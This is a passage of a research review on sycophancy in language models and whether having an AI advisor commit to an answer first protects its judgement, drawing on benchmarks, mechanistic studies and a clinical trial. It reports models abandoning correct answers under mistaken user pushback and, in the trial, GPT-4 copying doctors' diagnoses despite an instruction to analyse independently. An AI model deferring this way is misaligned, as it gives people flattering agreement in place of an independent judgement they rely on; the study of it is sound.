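2. The model received the question again, along with its first answer or "xx" in its place. The prompt also reported the answer of another AI and how often that AI was right, from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100%. The model then gave a final answer.

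The researchers invented the other AI, which let them choose its advice. Its answer could oppose the model's first answer, agree with it, or be another "xx" that gave no information. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions.

With opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 85.0% when it was hidden. In both conditions, it changed more often when the advice was said to be more accurate.

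Other models varied a good deal:

| Model | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |

All four rows show results for opposing advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview did a harder version of the task. GPT-4o changed its answer almost as often when it could see that answer as when it could not, so a visible record does not guarantee that a model will keep its answer. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, could not use the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with it than when the advice opposed it.

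When GPT-4o received no advice, it changed 0.7% of its answers if it could see them and 35.2% if it could not. Like the people in RAND's control group, it revised its answers without any feedback. A control copy of the advisor therefore has to see the same record as the main copy. Otherwise, its estimate will move more for reasons unrelated to the minister.

### Comparison with an ideal observer

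These rates don't show whether 85.0% was too high or 39.2% was too low. To find out, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer that updates by Bayes' rule. With two options and an advisor that is right with probability a, opposing advice changes the odds on the first answer like this:

new odds = old odds × (1 − a)/a

Suppose the model is 75% confident in its answer, or odds of 3 to 1, and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees. The new odds are 3 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.29, which is a probability of 56%. The model should become much less sure but keep its answer. More generally, it should switch only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, and it should ignore an advisor that is right only half the time.

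When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it fell far short of this standard. When its advisor was 50% accurate, Gemma needed to be about 77% confident to keep its answer even half the time. It needed to be 92% confident with a 60% accurate advisor and 96% confident with a 70% accurate one. An ideal observer would have needed just over 50%, 60% and 70%, respectively.

The next table compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the ideal observer's. A score of zero means that the two matched on average, and +0.210 means that Gemma's confidence averaged 21 percentage points too high.

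| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agreed with the first answer | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Opposed the first answer | −0.300 | +0.086 |

The top row isolates what the report calls the own-answer effect and the researchers call "choice-supportive bias". When the model received no advice and couldn't see its answer, its confidence was almost exactly right. When it saw its answer, its confidence rose by about 21 points, although it had learned nothing new about the city.

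The bottom row shows a second bias. When its answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's, compared with about 1.1 times as far for agreeing advice. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this differs from plain sycophancy, which they would expect to make the model overreact to both kinds of advice equally. They suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential to criticism.

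At first sight the score of +0.086 suggests that a visible record nearly solves the problem. But the model still overreacted to opposing advice when it could see its answer, by a factor of about 2.0 after the researchers allowed for the 21-point boost. The two biases simply pulled in opposite directions. We can see how this works by applying the average figures to the earlier example, in which confidence should fall by 19 points, from 75% to 56%:

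- With the answer hidden, the model overreacts by a factor of 2.58, and its confidence falls by 48 points to about 27%.
- With the answer shown, the model gains 21 points and loses about 38, and ends up at about 58%.

The second result is close to ideal only because two errors of about the same size happened to offset each other. They cancelled almost completely in the larger Gemma model, where the score with opposing advice went from −0.338 to +0.007. The score in GPT-4o went only from −0.312 to −0.250, because the errors did not cancel as well there. It would be unwise to rely on this effect in a minister's advisor, because nobody could know in advance how well the errors would cancel.

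The errors also can't cancel when the minister agrees with the advisor or has nothing to add. A visible record still raises the advisor's confidence in those cases. Any confidence figure for the minister's file should therefore be recorded before the advisor sees the minister's view, and should come from a copy of the model that can't see its earlier answer.

### Whose answer the model takes it to be

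Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why a visible answer has this effect. To check whether the model was just copying the answer without reconsidering the question, they asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it nearly always got right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its real one. It was clearly still processing the question, but it left an obvious mistake in place about a quarter of the time.

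Models might also have kept their visible answers because they give more weight to what is in their context than to what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. Across all types of advice, the model still changed its first answer less often when it could see it (17.2% of the time) than when it couldn't (33.2%).

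In the last experiment, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could be chance. The prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which might have encouraged doubt, but the result fits the idea that models stick to an answer because it is their own.

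When the first answer in the commit-first procedure comes from a separate conversation, the record of it probably has to look like the advisor's own to produce the own-answer effect. If the software tells the advisor that "an earlier analysis put the risk at 30%", the record may not make the advisor any firmer. It could still be useful as information, as the uninformed copy's verdict was in Christian and Mazor's tests.

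Models seem to be more confident in an answer that is presented as their own, even if they didn't write it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took multiple-choice questions and put each of the four options, right or wrong, into the conversation as if the model had just given it. They then asked how confident the model was in that answer, and repeated the test with the option in the user's message instead. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

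The extra confidence depended little on whether the answer was right. Only one of the four options could be correct, so a consistent model's confidence in them would add up to 100%. The totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend moving an answer into the user's message before asking the model how sure it is.

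They also point out that sycophancy should have produced the opposite result, more confidence in the user's answers. This is weaker evidence against sycophancy than it looks, because the user's message only listed the answer and didn't say that the user believed it. A minister who says "I think it's 70%" puts more pressure on a model than a message that only lists an answer.

These results create a dilemma. An advisor will be more likely to keep the 30% estimate if it sees the number as its own, though partly for a bad reason. If it sees the number as someone else's, it will probably judge it more fairly but may drop it more easily. One solution is to use two copies of the model. One sees the record as its own and answers the minister, while the other sees it with no author named and assesses whether it still looks right. Protecting the record from tampering is also important, since a model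 might defend a false entry as readily as a real one.

A visible answer can also affect the answers to other questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a "yes" or "no" into a model's earlier turn and then asked a different question about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" In 22 open models, the first answer changed how likely the model was to say yes to the second question, typically by 6 to 22 percentage points. The direction was hard to predict. In one small Qwen model, the second answer moved in the same direction as the first for 12% of question pairs when the model played a survey respondent, but for 81% when it played a helpful assistant.

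A minister will often have several related questions, such as whether the talks will fail, whether the other side will walk out and whether a deal would survive a vote in parliament. Armstrong's results suggest asking each one in a fresh conversation. Otherwise the first recorded estimate may influence the later ones, and the estimates may seem to support each other only because of that influence.

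### Stated confidence and standing by an answer

The record could also include the advisor's confidence, so that the advisor is expected to hold firm only when its confidence is high. This works only if stated confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with eight models, including four that reason at length before they answer. Each model answered a question and reported its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose between sending it to a user and replying "I don't know".

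Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran measured both with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For correctness, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Across all the tests, the score for the decision was 0.16 higher on average, and the gap was about as large in the reasoning models.

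In Google's Gemma 4, the decision seemed largely settled as soon as the model had answered. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity at that point, before any mention of a later choice, could predict the decision with a score of 0.94, but could predict whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66.

In the four models that did not reason first, the probability the model gave its chosen option when it answered was a better guide to correctness. It predicted correctness and the later decision about equally well. This probability is less useful in reasoning models, where much of the uncertainty is resolved before the final answer, and it is unavailable for many commercial models.

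If an advisor tells the minister "30%, and I'm very confident in that", its stated confidence may be a better guide to whether it will defend the figure than to whether the figure is any good. The 30% is a forecast about the talks, so the minister's staff can compare many such forecasts with what happened and calculate a Brier score. Kumaran tested confidence in answers to exam and trivia questions, so the results are only weak evidence of how well models forecast events.

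### From fictitious advisors to complaining users

The 2025 experiments differ from a minister's office in several ways. The questions were short and had known answers, while a forecast about negotiations draws on a lot of uncertain evidence. The models tested are now old. The opposing advice came from a fictitious AI with a stated accuracy, while a minister has no such score and is the person the advisor serves. Barkett's experiment with job titles suggests that the minister's higher rank could make an advisor give way more often.

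*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) fills some of these gaps. The study tested five of Google's Gemini models, up to Gemini 4.0 Argon, on longer work such as reports and code, with simulated users who complained about it. Before reading a complaint, the model privately listed the main claims in its work, what it had checked, and how confident it was in each claim. It then followed a rule. If it had been confident and the complaint was vague, it kept the work and asked what was wrong. If the complaint was specific, it checked the point and changed the work only if it found an error.

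In one test, users wrongly complained about reports that were sound. The timing of the record made a large difference:

| When the model made its record | Sound reports it spoiled after a mistaken complaint |
|---|---|
| Never | 54.7% |
| After reading the complaint | 45.3% |
| Before reading the complaint | 12.0% |

In the last two rows, the models used the same kind of record and the same rule, so the benefit came mostly from making the record first. This is the closest parallel to the students with their sheets of paper, and it also included reports that really were flawed, a check that the 1955 experiment lacked. Models with an early record still fixed 23 of the 25 flawed reports, compared with 24 of 25 for models with no record. Twenty-five reports are too few to show whether firm models in general remain open to correction.

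The first row also shows the limits of the own-answer effect. The model could see its own report in the conversation and still spoiled more than half of the sound reports. In a separate test on computer code, Bui found that neither the record nor the rule worked alone, because models with only the record treated any objection as an instruction to change their answer, and models with only the rule had to judge their work from scratch after reading the complaint.

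In the same test, when a user objected without pointing to a fault, the models lost about as much confidence in code that worked as in code that didn't. Such a complaint is equally likely whether or not the code works (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should not have changed their confidence at all.

The rule depends on the model's own confidence, which may be a poor guide to whether the model is right. Bui found that confidence was reliable when it rested on a concrete check, such as a test that the code had passed, and less reliable when the model was guessing. A political forecast has no such test. The nearest equivalent would be a list of the facts behind the 30%, with sources, so that the advisor could see which of them the minister's objection affects.

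The benefit also varied between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash spoiled every sound report without a record and a third of them with one. Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest model in the study, spoiled none of its 15 reports without a record and one with a record. But on the code, Argon wrongly reversed its judgment on about 9% to 10% of the requirements the code already met. An early record with the rule reduced this to zero.

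## A benchmark comparing opinions given before and after the model's answer

Kumaran and Bui always challenged a model after it had answered. Their experiments therefore can't show whether answering first protects a model better than hearing the user's view along with the question, which a minister choosing between those two orders needs to know. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard test that other researchers can rerun, in which a simulated user challenges each model before and after it has answered.

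### The questions and the challenges

The benchmark has 500 algebra questions from the AMPS dataset and 500 medical questions from MedQuAD. Fanous and colleagues put them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now long out of date. A version of GPT-4o marked each reply right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

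The challenges came in four strengths, and each added something to the one before:

1. A simple challenge objected to the model's answer.
2. An "ethos" challenge added a claim of expertise.
3. A justification challenge added an argument for a different answer.
4. A citation challenge added a reference and an abstract, which a small Llama model had made up.

Late challenges ("in-context" in the paper) followed the model's answer in the same conversation. Early challenges ("preemptive") came with the question in a new conversation, so the model had no earlier answer in its context.

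Fanous and colleagues counted every change between right and wrong answers as sycophancy. They called a change from wrong to right "progressive" (43.5% of all scored replies) and a change from right to wrong "regressive" (14.7%). The split is useful, but some progressive changes are warranted revisions rather than sycophancy.

### The rates for the two timings

SycEval's most cited figures are sycophancy rates of 61.75% for early challenges and 56.52% for late ones. The abstract presents them as if they covered the whole benchmark, but the results section shows that they cover only the maths questions.

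| Share of scored replies that changed | Early challenge | Late challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, all changes | 61.75% | 56.52% |
| Maths, right to wrong | 8.13% | 3.54% |
| Medicine, all changes | 56.99% | 56.63% |
| Medicine, right to wrong | 27.6% | 27.5% |
| Both subjects, all changes | 59.8% | 56.6% |

The last two rows come from the paper's published counts. On the medical questions, timing made no detectable difference. On the maths questions, the early challenge more than doubled the share of replies that went from right to wrong, and this increase accounts for 4.6 points of the 5.2-point difference between the two timings. Fanous and colleagues suggest that without an earlier conversation to refer to, models settle for surface-level agreement with the user. If so, answering first would make an advisor slightly less prone to such agreement.

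Some of the changes after an early challenge probably had nothing to do with the user. The model was answering from scratch, and models often change an answer they can't see even when nobody has challenged it, as GPT-4o did in Kumaran's experiment. SycEval had no control in which a model answered each question twice without a challenge.

### The prompts differed in more than timing

In September 2026, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a bigger problem. In SycEval's simple condition, the early challenge named a particular answer and the late one didn't. An early challenge has to name one, since the model hasn't said anything yet for the user to object to. Timing and naming therefore changed together, and the benchmark had no way to separate their effects. Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late challenge that names an answer:

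| Challenge | What the user says, in paraphrase | Names an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Late, from SycEval | I think you're wrong. Are you sure? | No |
| Late, added by Gupta and colleagues | I think the answer is X. I think you're wrong. Are you sure? | Yes |
| Early, from SycEval | Why is X the answer to this question? | Yes |

All three prompts also ask for a concise answer. Comparing the two late challenges shows the effect of naming an answer, and comparing the two prompts that name an answer shows the effect of timing.

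Gupta and colleagues ran the comparison on three small open models, using multiple-choice questions and SycEval's own free-text questions. They measured how often the model ended up with X, a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right and the right answer if its first answer was wrong. The table gives differences in percentage points. A plus sign in the last column means the model followed the user more often when the challenge came early.

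| Model and task | SycEval's comparison, early minus late | Part due to naming | Part due to timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 |

In SycEval's original comparison, early challenges look more effective than later ones in all five rows. When both challenges name an answer, later challenges are more effective in three of the five. For Qwen3-4B on multiple choice, most of the early challenges' advantage remains, and a rerun with fresh samples gave nearly the same result. The 5.7-point advantage that remains for that model on free text could be chance.

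SycEval's four strengths of challenge can be used to test this explanation, because the two stronger kinds, justification and citation, name an answer at both timings. If naming is the cause, adding an answer to the late challenge should matter only for the two weaker kinds. For Llama on free text, it raised the rate by 49.5 points for simple challenges and 47.5 for those claiming expertise, but by only 5.9 and 4.3 points for the two stronger kinds. The published 5.2-point gap combines all four strengths, so naming can have distorted only part of the data behind it. Nobody has rerun the corrected comparison on the three commercial models that Fanous and colleagues tested, so the true effect of timing on those models is unknown.

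A minister who says "I think it's 70%" names an answer whether or not the advisor has already given an estimate. The relevant test of the commit-first procedure therefore compares users who name an answer before the model responds with users who name one afterwards. The results are discouraging. On multiple-choice questions, Llama lost 22.7% of its right answers when the user named a wrong answer at the start, and 59.2% when the user did so afterwards. Qwen3-4B's losses, however, fell from 6.9% to 1.0%.

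The corrected prompts still differ, because only the late one includes an explicit statement that the model is wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference by using the sentence "I think the answer is X" at both timings. The paper tested small open models on questions they got right on their own. The trained assistants switched to the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of these questions, depending on the model, when the sentence came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came after the model had answered.

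Being sure of an answer didn't protect most of these models from yielding either. Yao and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred its own answer to the user's before it heard from the user. Models rarely gave up their firmest answers when the user spoke first, but every version of OLMo 2 that the team could test gave up all of them when the user spoke second. Qwen2.5 was the exception and gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, though it gave up nearly all of its loosely held ones. The models replied with a single letter and didn't reason first, so an advisor that thinks at length might behave differently. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models from 2026 and found that some yielded more when the user spoke first, and others when the user spoke second.

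Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, have since rerun SycEval on three families of small open models, using prompts that name an answer either before or after the model gives its own. The finished models abandoned between 43% and 68% of the answers they had got right. That is far above the original benchmark's 14.7%, partly because Yang and colleagues excluded questions the model had initially got wrong. Their headline rates combine the two timings, so they don't show which is worse.

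### Where the formatting instruction goes

SycEval's late challenge also asks for a concise answer, which Gupta and colleagues found to be a second confound. Benchmarks often include such an instruction so that software can mark the replies. To test whether its position mattered, the researchers used a stricter instruction, to reply with only a letter, and moved it from the challenge to the original question. On the same 36 questions, moving it made Qwen2.5-3B give way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often.

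The difference between the two models is statistically significant by itself, but not after the strictest correction for the number of tests in the paper. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly when it was moved. A cleaner test on free text moved SycEval's own sentence and kept its wording the same. In that test, the share of right answers that Llama abandoned fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while Qwen3-4B's overall rate of giving way hardly changed.

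A minister could easily create the same problem by ending the reveal with "just give me the number". Putting any instruction about format in the original question would be safer. An office comparing two advisors should also keep the instruction in the same place for both, or it may mistake an effect of the prompt for a difference between the advisors.

### A follow-up compared with a side-by-side choice

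Answering first may not protect a model from the user's view, because that view then comes as an objection, and models have learned to accommodate objections. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this by presenting the same counterargument in two ways. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. The first model was right in about half of the pairs, and the other model was right in the rest.

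In the follow-up version, a user replied to the model with the other answer and its full reasoning. In the side-by-side version, the model saw both answers at once in a new prompt and had to choose the more accurate one. Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when it came as a follow-up. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its right answers in the follow-up version and 13.4% in the side-by-side version, and Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% and 43.4%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, abandoning 26.8% in the follow-up version and 35.7% in the side-by-side version.

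Kim and Khashabi also tried challenges that gave no reasoning. A formal one asked the model to assess "Answer: C", and a casual one just said "The answer should be C." The casual version was far more persuasive.

The next table shows averages across the eight models. Its last two columns show how many answers would be correct after 100 disagreements if the model had started with 50 or 80 correct answers. These figures are based on the assumptions that the same rates would apply in both cases and that the model never switched to a third option.

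| How the model met the other answer | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers put right | Right at the end, starting from 50 | Right at the end, starting from 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% | 62 | 66 |
| Follow-up, with reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61 | 57 |
| Follow-up, formal, answer only | 16% | 32% | 58 | 73 |
| Follow-up, casual, answer only | 76% | 93% | 59 | 38 |

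When the model and its challenger are right equally often, the way the challenger's answer is presented makes little difference. The side-by-side choice preserves more of the model's right answers but corrects fewer of its wrong ones, and these effects nearly cancel out. When the model is right 80% of the time, the side-by-side choice ends up nine answers ahead of the follow-up with the same reasoning, and the casual follow-up does very badly. Even with the side-by-side choice, the model then gets fewer answers right than if it had ignored every challenge. An advisor that forecasts much better than its minister therefore stands to lose the most accuracy when it learns the minister's view in conversation.

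The models did respond to the quality of the arguments. Another model scored the reasoning on both sides in 319 of the disagreements. The challenger's reasoning was slightly better on average when the first model had changed its answer, and the first model's reasoning was clearly better when it hadn't. Kim and Khashabi advise anyone who wants to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as a choice between answers. For the minister, that would mean giving a fresh copy of the advisor both estimates and the reasons for them, without saying which estimate is the minister's.

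### Two routes inside the model

An experiment on the internal workings of models helps explain these results. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which are small components that copy information from one part of the text to another. The researchers wanted to know which heads carry a user's opinion and whether the same heads retrieve the answer.

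They chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong option, and then:

1. They ran the model on the question without the opinion and saved the output of every head.
2. They ran it again with the opinion, but replaced one head's output with the saved version.
3. They checked how far this moved the model back towards the right answer. If it moved a lot, that head had been helping the opinion to take effect.

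They also needed to rule out heads that handle answers of any kind, so they used a version of each question with no user opinion and with the right answer under a different letter. A head that mattered in this version was helping to look up the answer, regardless of what the user thought.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the model began to look up its answer at around layer 17. The opinion had reached the end of the prompt by about layer 12. The opinion therefore didn't overwrite an answer that the model had already found. It got there first and steered the search, so that later heads fetched the user's option in place of the right one. A small number of early heads did most of this work. Replacing the output of just four cut the share of wrong, agreeing answers from 100% to 13.5%. (It started at 100% because the researchers had picked only questions on which the model gave in.)

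When the user pushed back without naming an answer, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named an option. Several of the other six carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it so that another answer can replace it. Sycophantic agreement therefore has at least two internal mechanisms, one that moves the model towards the user's answer and one that moves it away from its own.

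The two routes may also come from different stages of training. Chen and colleagues found the opinion heads in a version of Llama that had not yet been trained as an assistant, though that training more than doubled the heads' effect. Yao and colleagues found that base models, which have had no assistant training, already defer to a claim in the prompt, but that most of them keep their answer when a user only asks whether they are sure. Every assistant trained from those models changed its answer more often in response to that question. Fixing one of these behaviours might therefore leave the other unchanged.

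### What committing first can block

Chen and colleagues didn't test the commit-first procedure, so its effect on these routes is an inference. The advisor records its estimate before the context contains any opinion that could steer the search or pushback that could suppress an answer. Neither should therefore affect the estimate, as long as the question itself doesn't reveal the minister's view.

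The evidence suggests that committing first does not close the opinion route for the rest of the conversation, so bare pushback is not the only remaining risk. When the user named a wrong option after the model had answered correctly, Chen and colleagues found that eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the opinion came with the question. The model seems to look up its answer again each time it replies, and by then the user's opinion is in the context. All three models also gave in more often when the opinion came after their answer than when it came with the question, which agrees with what Yao and colleagues found.

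After the reveal, either pushback or the minister's opinion could change the advisor's answer, and how much each one matters depends on the model. Bare pushback changed the answer on 38.6% of questions for Llama, 10.7% for Mistral and 0.8% for Gemma. An office can largely avoid this effect by never sending the advisor a bare "Are you sure?", which contains almost no information about the talks. It can't avoid the effect of the minister's opinion this way, because the purpose of the reveal is to tell the advisor what the minister thinks.

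## A clinical trial that varied whether the doctor or the AI went first

SycEval and the studies that followed it used simulated users, so they can't show how experienced professionals decide after consulting a model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 American doctors. Some read the AI's view of a case before forming their own, and the others formed their view first and then showed it to the AI.

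### Two orders and a joint summary

An earlier trial with the same cases had found that doctors with access to GPT-4 did no better than doctors without it, and worse than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues thought the problem might be how doctors used the model. They wrote a long set of standing instructions that made GPT-4 act as a diagnostic colleague, without retraining it.

Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases drawn from real patients. For each case the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Physicians who didn't know where an answer came from marked it out of 19. The team randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors to one of two orders:

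- **AI first.** The doctor pasted the case into the system and could read its five diagnoses and seven next steps before writing anything. In this group, 27 doctors completed 108 cases.
- **AI second.** The doctor answered with the help of ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and those answers into the system together. After reading the AI's response, the doctor kept or revised each answer. In this group, 43 doctors completed 146 cases.

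The system could then produce a table that compared the two views, showed who had suggested each diagnosis, and included a critique of each one. AI-second doctors were meant to get this table automatically, although the AI left it out in 10% of their cases. AI-first doctors could choose whether to see it. Both groups could also discuss the case freely with the AI before submitting their final answers.

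In the AI-first order, the AI committed to an answer before it saw the doctor's. In the AI-second order, the doctor answered first, but as a safeguard, the standing instructions told the AI to analyse the case by itself before considering the doctor's answers.

### Scores under the two orders

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
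| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did clearly better with the AI than without it in either order. The three-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more, so a modest advantage for AI first is still quite possible.

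The paper gives three scores for the AI alone. The results section gives 87%, which is the right figure to compare with the doctors' scores because both are means. The discussion section gives a median of 89.5%. The abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the same median rounded up, and reports it alongside the doctors' means. All three figures are based on 30 of the AI's answers, five for each case. Whichever figure is used, doctors working with the AI did not outscore the AI alone.

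The 75% figure comes from the AI-second doctors' own first answers, so their rise to 82% includes any gain they would have made by looking at the case again. The trial had no control group like RAND's to measure that gain. The AI-first doctors answered only once, so a second look can't explain their lead over the 75%, but that comparison is between different doctors.

The two groups' scores differed most on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the "clinically actionable" decisions. Doctors in the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The groups scored almost the same on the rest of the test, which covered the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence for each.

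This result is weaker than it first appears. The actionable decisions carry only 4 of the 19 marks, so the 8.9-point difference is about a third of a mark per case. The team also tested it with a method that treats every case as independent, even though each doctor contributed about four cases. A doctor who does well on one case will probably do well on the next, so the published interval understates the uncertainty. The paper describes the trial as exploratory.

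Even if the advantage is real, it has two possible explanations. AI-first doctors may have received better advice because the AI hadn't seen their opinions. Or they may have followed the AI more closely, which would have helped because the AI alone scored 12 points higher than unaided doctors. The trial can't separate these explanations, because reversing the order changed both what the AI had seen and what the doctor had seen. Only the first explanation would give a minister a reason to use the commit-first procedure, since the second would just support deferring to an advisor that is better than the minister.

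### Was the AI's analysis independent?

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the AI was not following the instruction to work independently. So after the trial, the team took a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each order, and measured how much the AI's supposedly independent list overlapped with a doctor's.

AI-first doctors wrote no answers before seeing the AI's, so the team used the AI-second doctors' first answers as the comparison for both groups. The AI had those answers in its context only in the AI-second cases. Any overlap in the AI-first cases therefore shows how often a doctor and the AI reach the same conclusions just by reading the same case.

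| What the AI's list included | AI had not seen the doctor's answers (AI first) | AI had seen them (AI second) |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the doctor's next steps | 24% | 52% |

Each column has 29 cases, and the first row compares 1 case with 14. An exact test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 5,000 tries. The gap for next steps, 7 cases against 15, is less certain, because chance would produce one at least that large about 6% of the time. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent.

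The check is good evidence that the instruction did not keep the AI's list independent. No doctors used a version of the system without the instruction, so it may still have helped a little. The check is also limited because the sample covered only two of the six cases and the AI was a version of GPT-4 that is now long out of date. In addition, GPT-4o decided whether two phrases meant the same thing, and an AI that has read the doctor's wording may reuse it, which would make matches easier to spot. That could explain part of the rise from 3% to 48%, but probably not all of it.

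A later simulation makes a fluke less likely. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's cases and instructions to GPT-4o. The share of its lists that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8.3% without the doctor's answers to 79.4% with them.

The instruction's failure isn't surprising, given what Chen and colleagues found inside smaller models. The doctor's answers were already in the AI's context when it began to write, so it couldn't leave them unread as a person could with a colleague's notes. Sending the case and the doctor's answers in separate requests would have avoided this.

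### Why a copied diagnosis matters

The overlap is a problem because the doctors had read the same case as the AI, so they mainly added their own opinion of it rather than useful new facts. Some of their diagnoses were no doubt correct and would have improved the AI's list because the AI would have missed them. But the doctor already had those diagnoses and wanted a second opinion on them.

The table at the end of the consultation labelled each diagnosis as coming from the doctor, the AI or both. The label "both" looks like confirmation, but it is much weaker evidence if the AI took the diagnosis from the doctor. We can use likelihood ratios to see how much weaker. Suppose an AI that hasn't seen the doctor's main diagnosis would name the same one 60% of the time if that diagnosis is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the AI agrees, the likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, and a doctor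 who was 50% sure should become 86% sure.

Now suppose the AI sees the diagnosis, copies it half the time, and otherwise assesses the case independently. It will agree 80% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 55% of the time if it is wrong. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and the same doctor should become only 59% sure. The table would look the same whether or not the AI had seen the diagnosis, so the doctor could easily be far too confident.

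In the trial, 96% of AI-first doctors and 97% of AI-second doctors agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. The rates were nearly the same even though the AI's agreement was probably much weaker evidence for the AI-second doctors. The survey didn't test whether the added confidence was justified.

A minister who tells the advisor "I think it's 70%" and gets back "about 65%" is in the same position, unless an earlier estimate from the advisor is on record. The trial doesn't show whether an AI that answers first will keep its answer in later discussion, because Everett and colleagues compared only the AI's first lists.

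### When people see the AI's answer first

When the AI goes first, its list is independent of the doctor's view, but the doctor may anchor on it. Everett and colleagues suspected that doctors in their trial had anchored on the AI's list, though they didn't measure this. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had measured anchoring earlier, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company.

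Each radiologist looked at the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI, an image classifier rather than a language model, gave a confidence for every finding and flagged in red those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional reading first, then saw the AI's output and could change their minds. The correct answers came from the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists.

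Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who recorded their own reading first. Most findings were absent and easy to rule out, so the effect is much smaller in these averages than among the findings the AI flagged. Radiologists marked flagged findings as present in 71% of readings when they saw the AI's output from the start, and in 65% when they recorded their own reading first.

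The 60% threshold allowed a sharper test. The AI's confidence is almost the same for a finding at 59% and one at 61%, but only the second gets a flag. If radiologists respond to the flag itself, their readings should jump at that point:

| AI's confidence in the finding | Marked present, AI shown immediately | Marked present, provisional reading first |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
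| 60% to 65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

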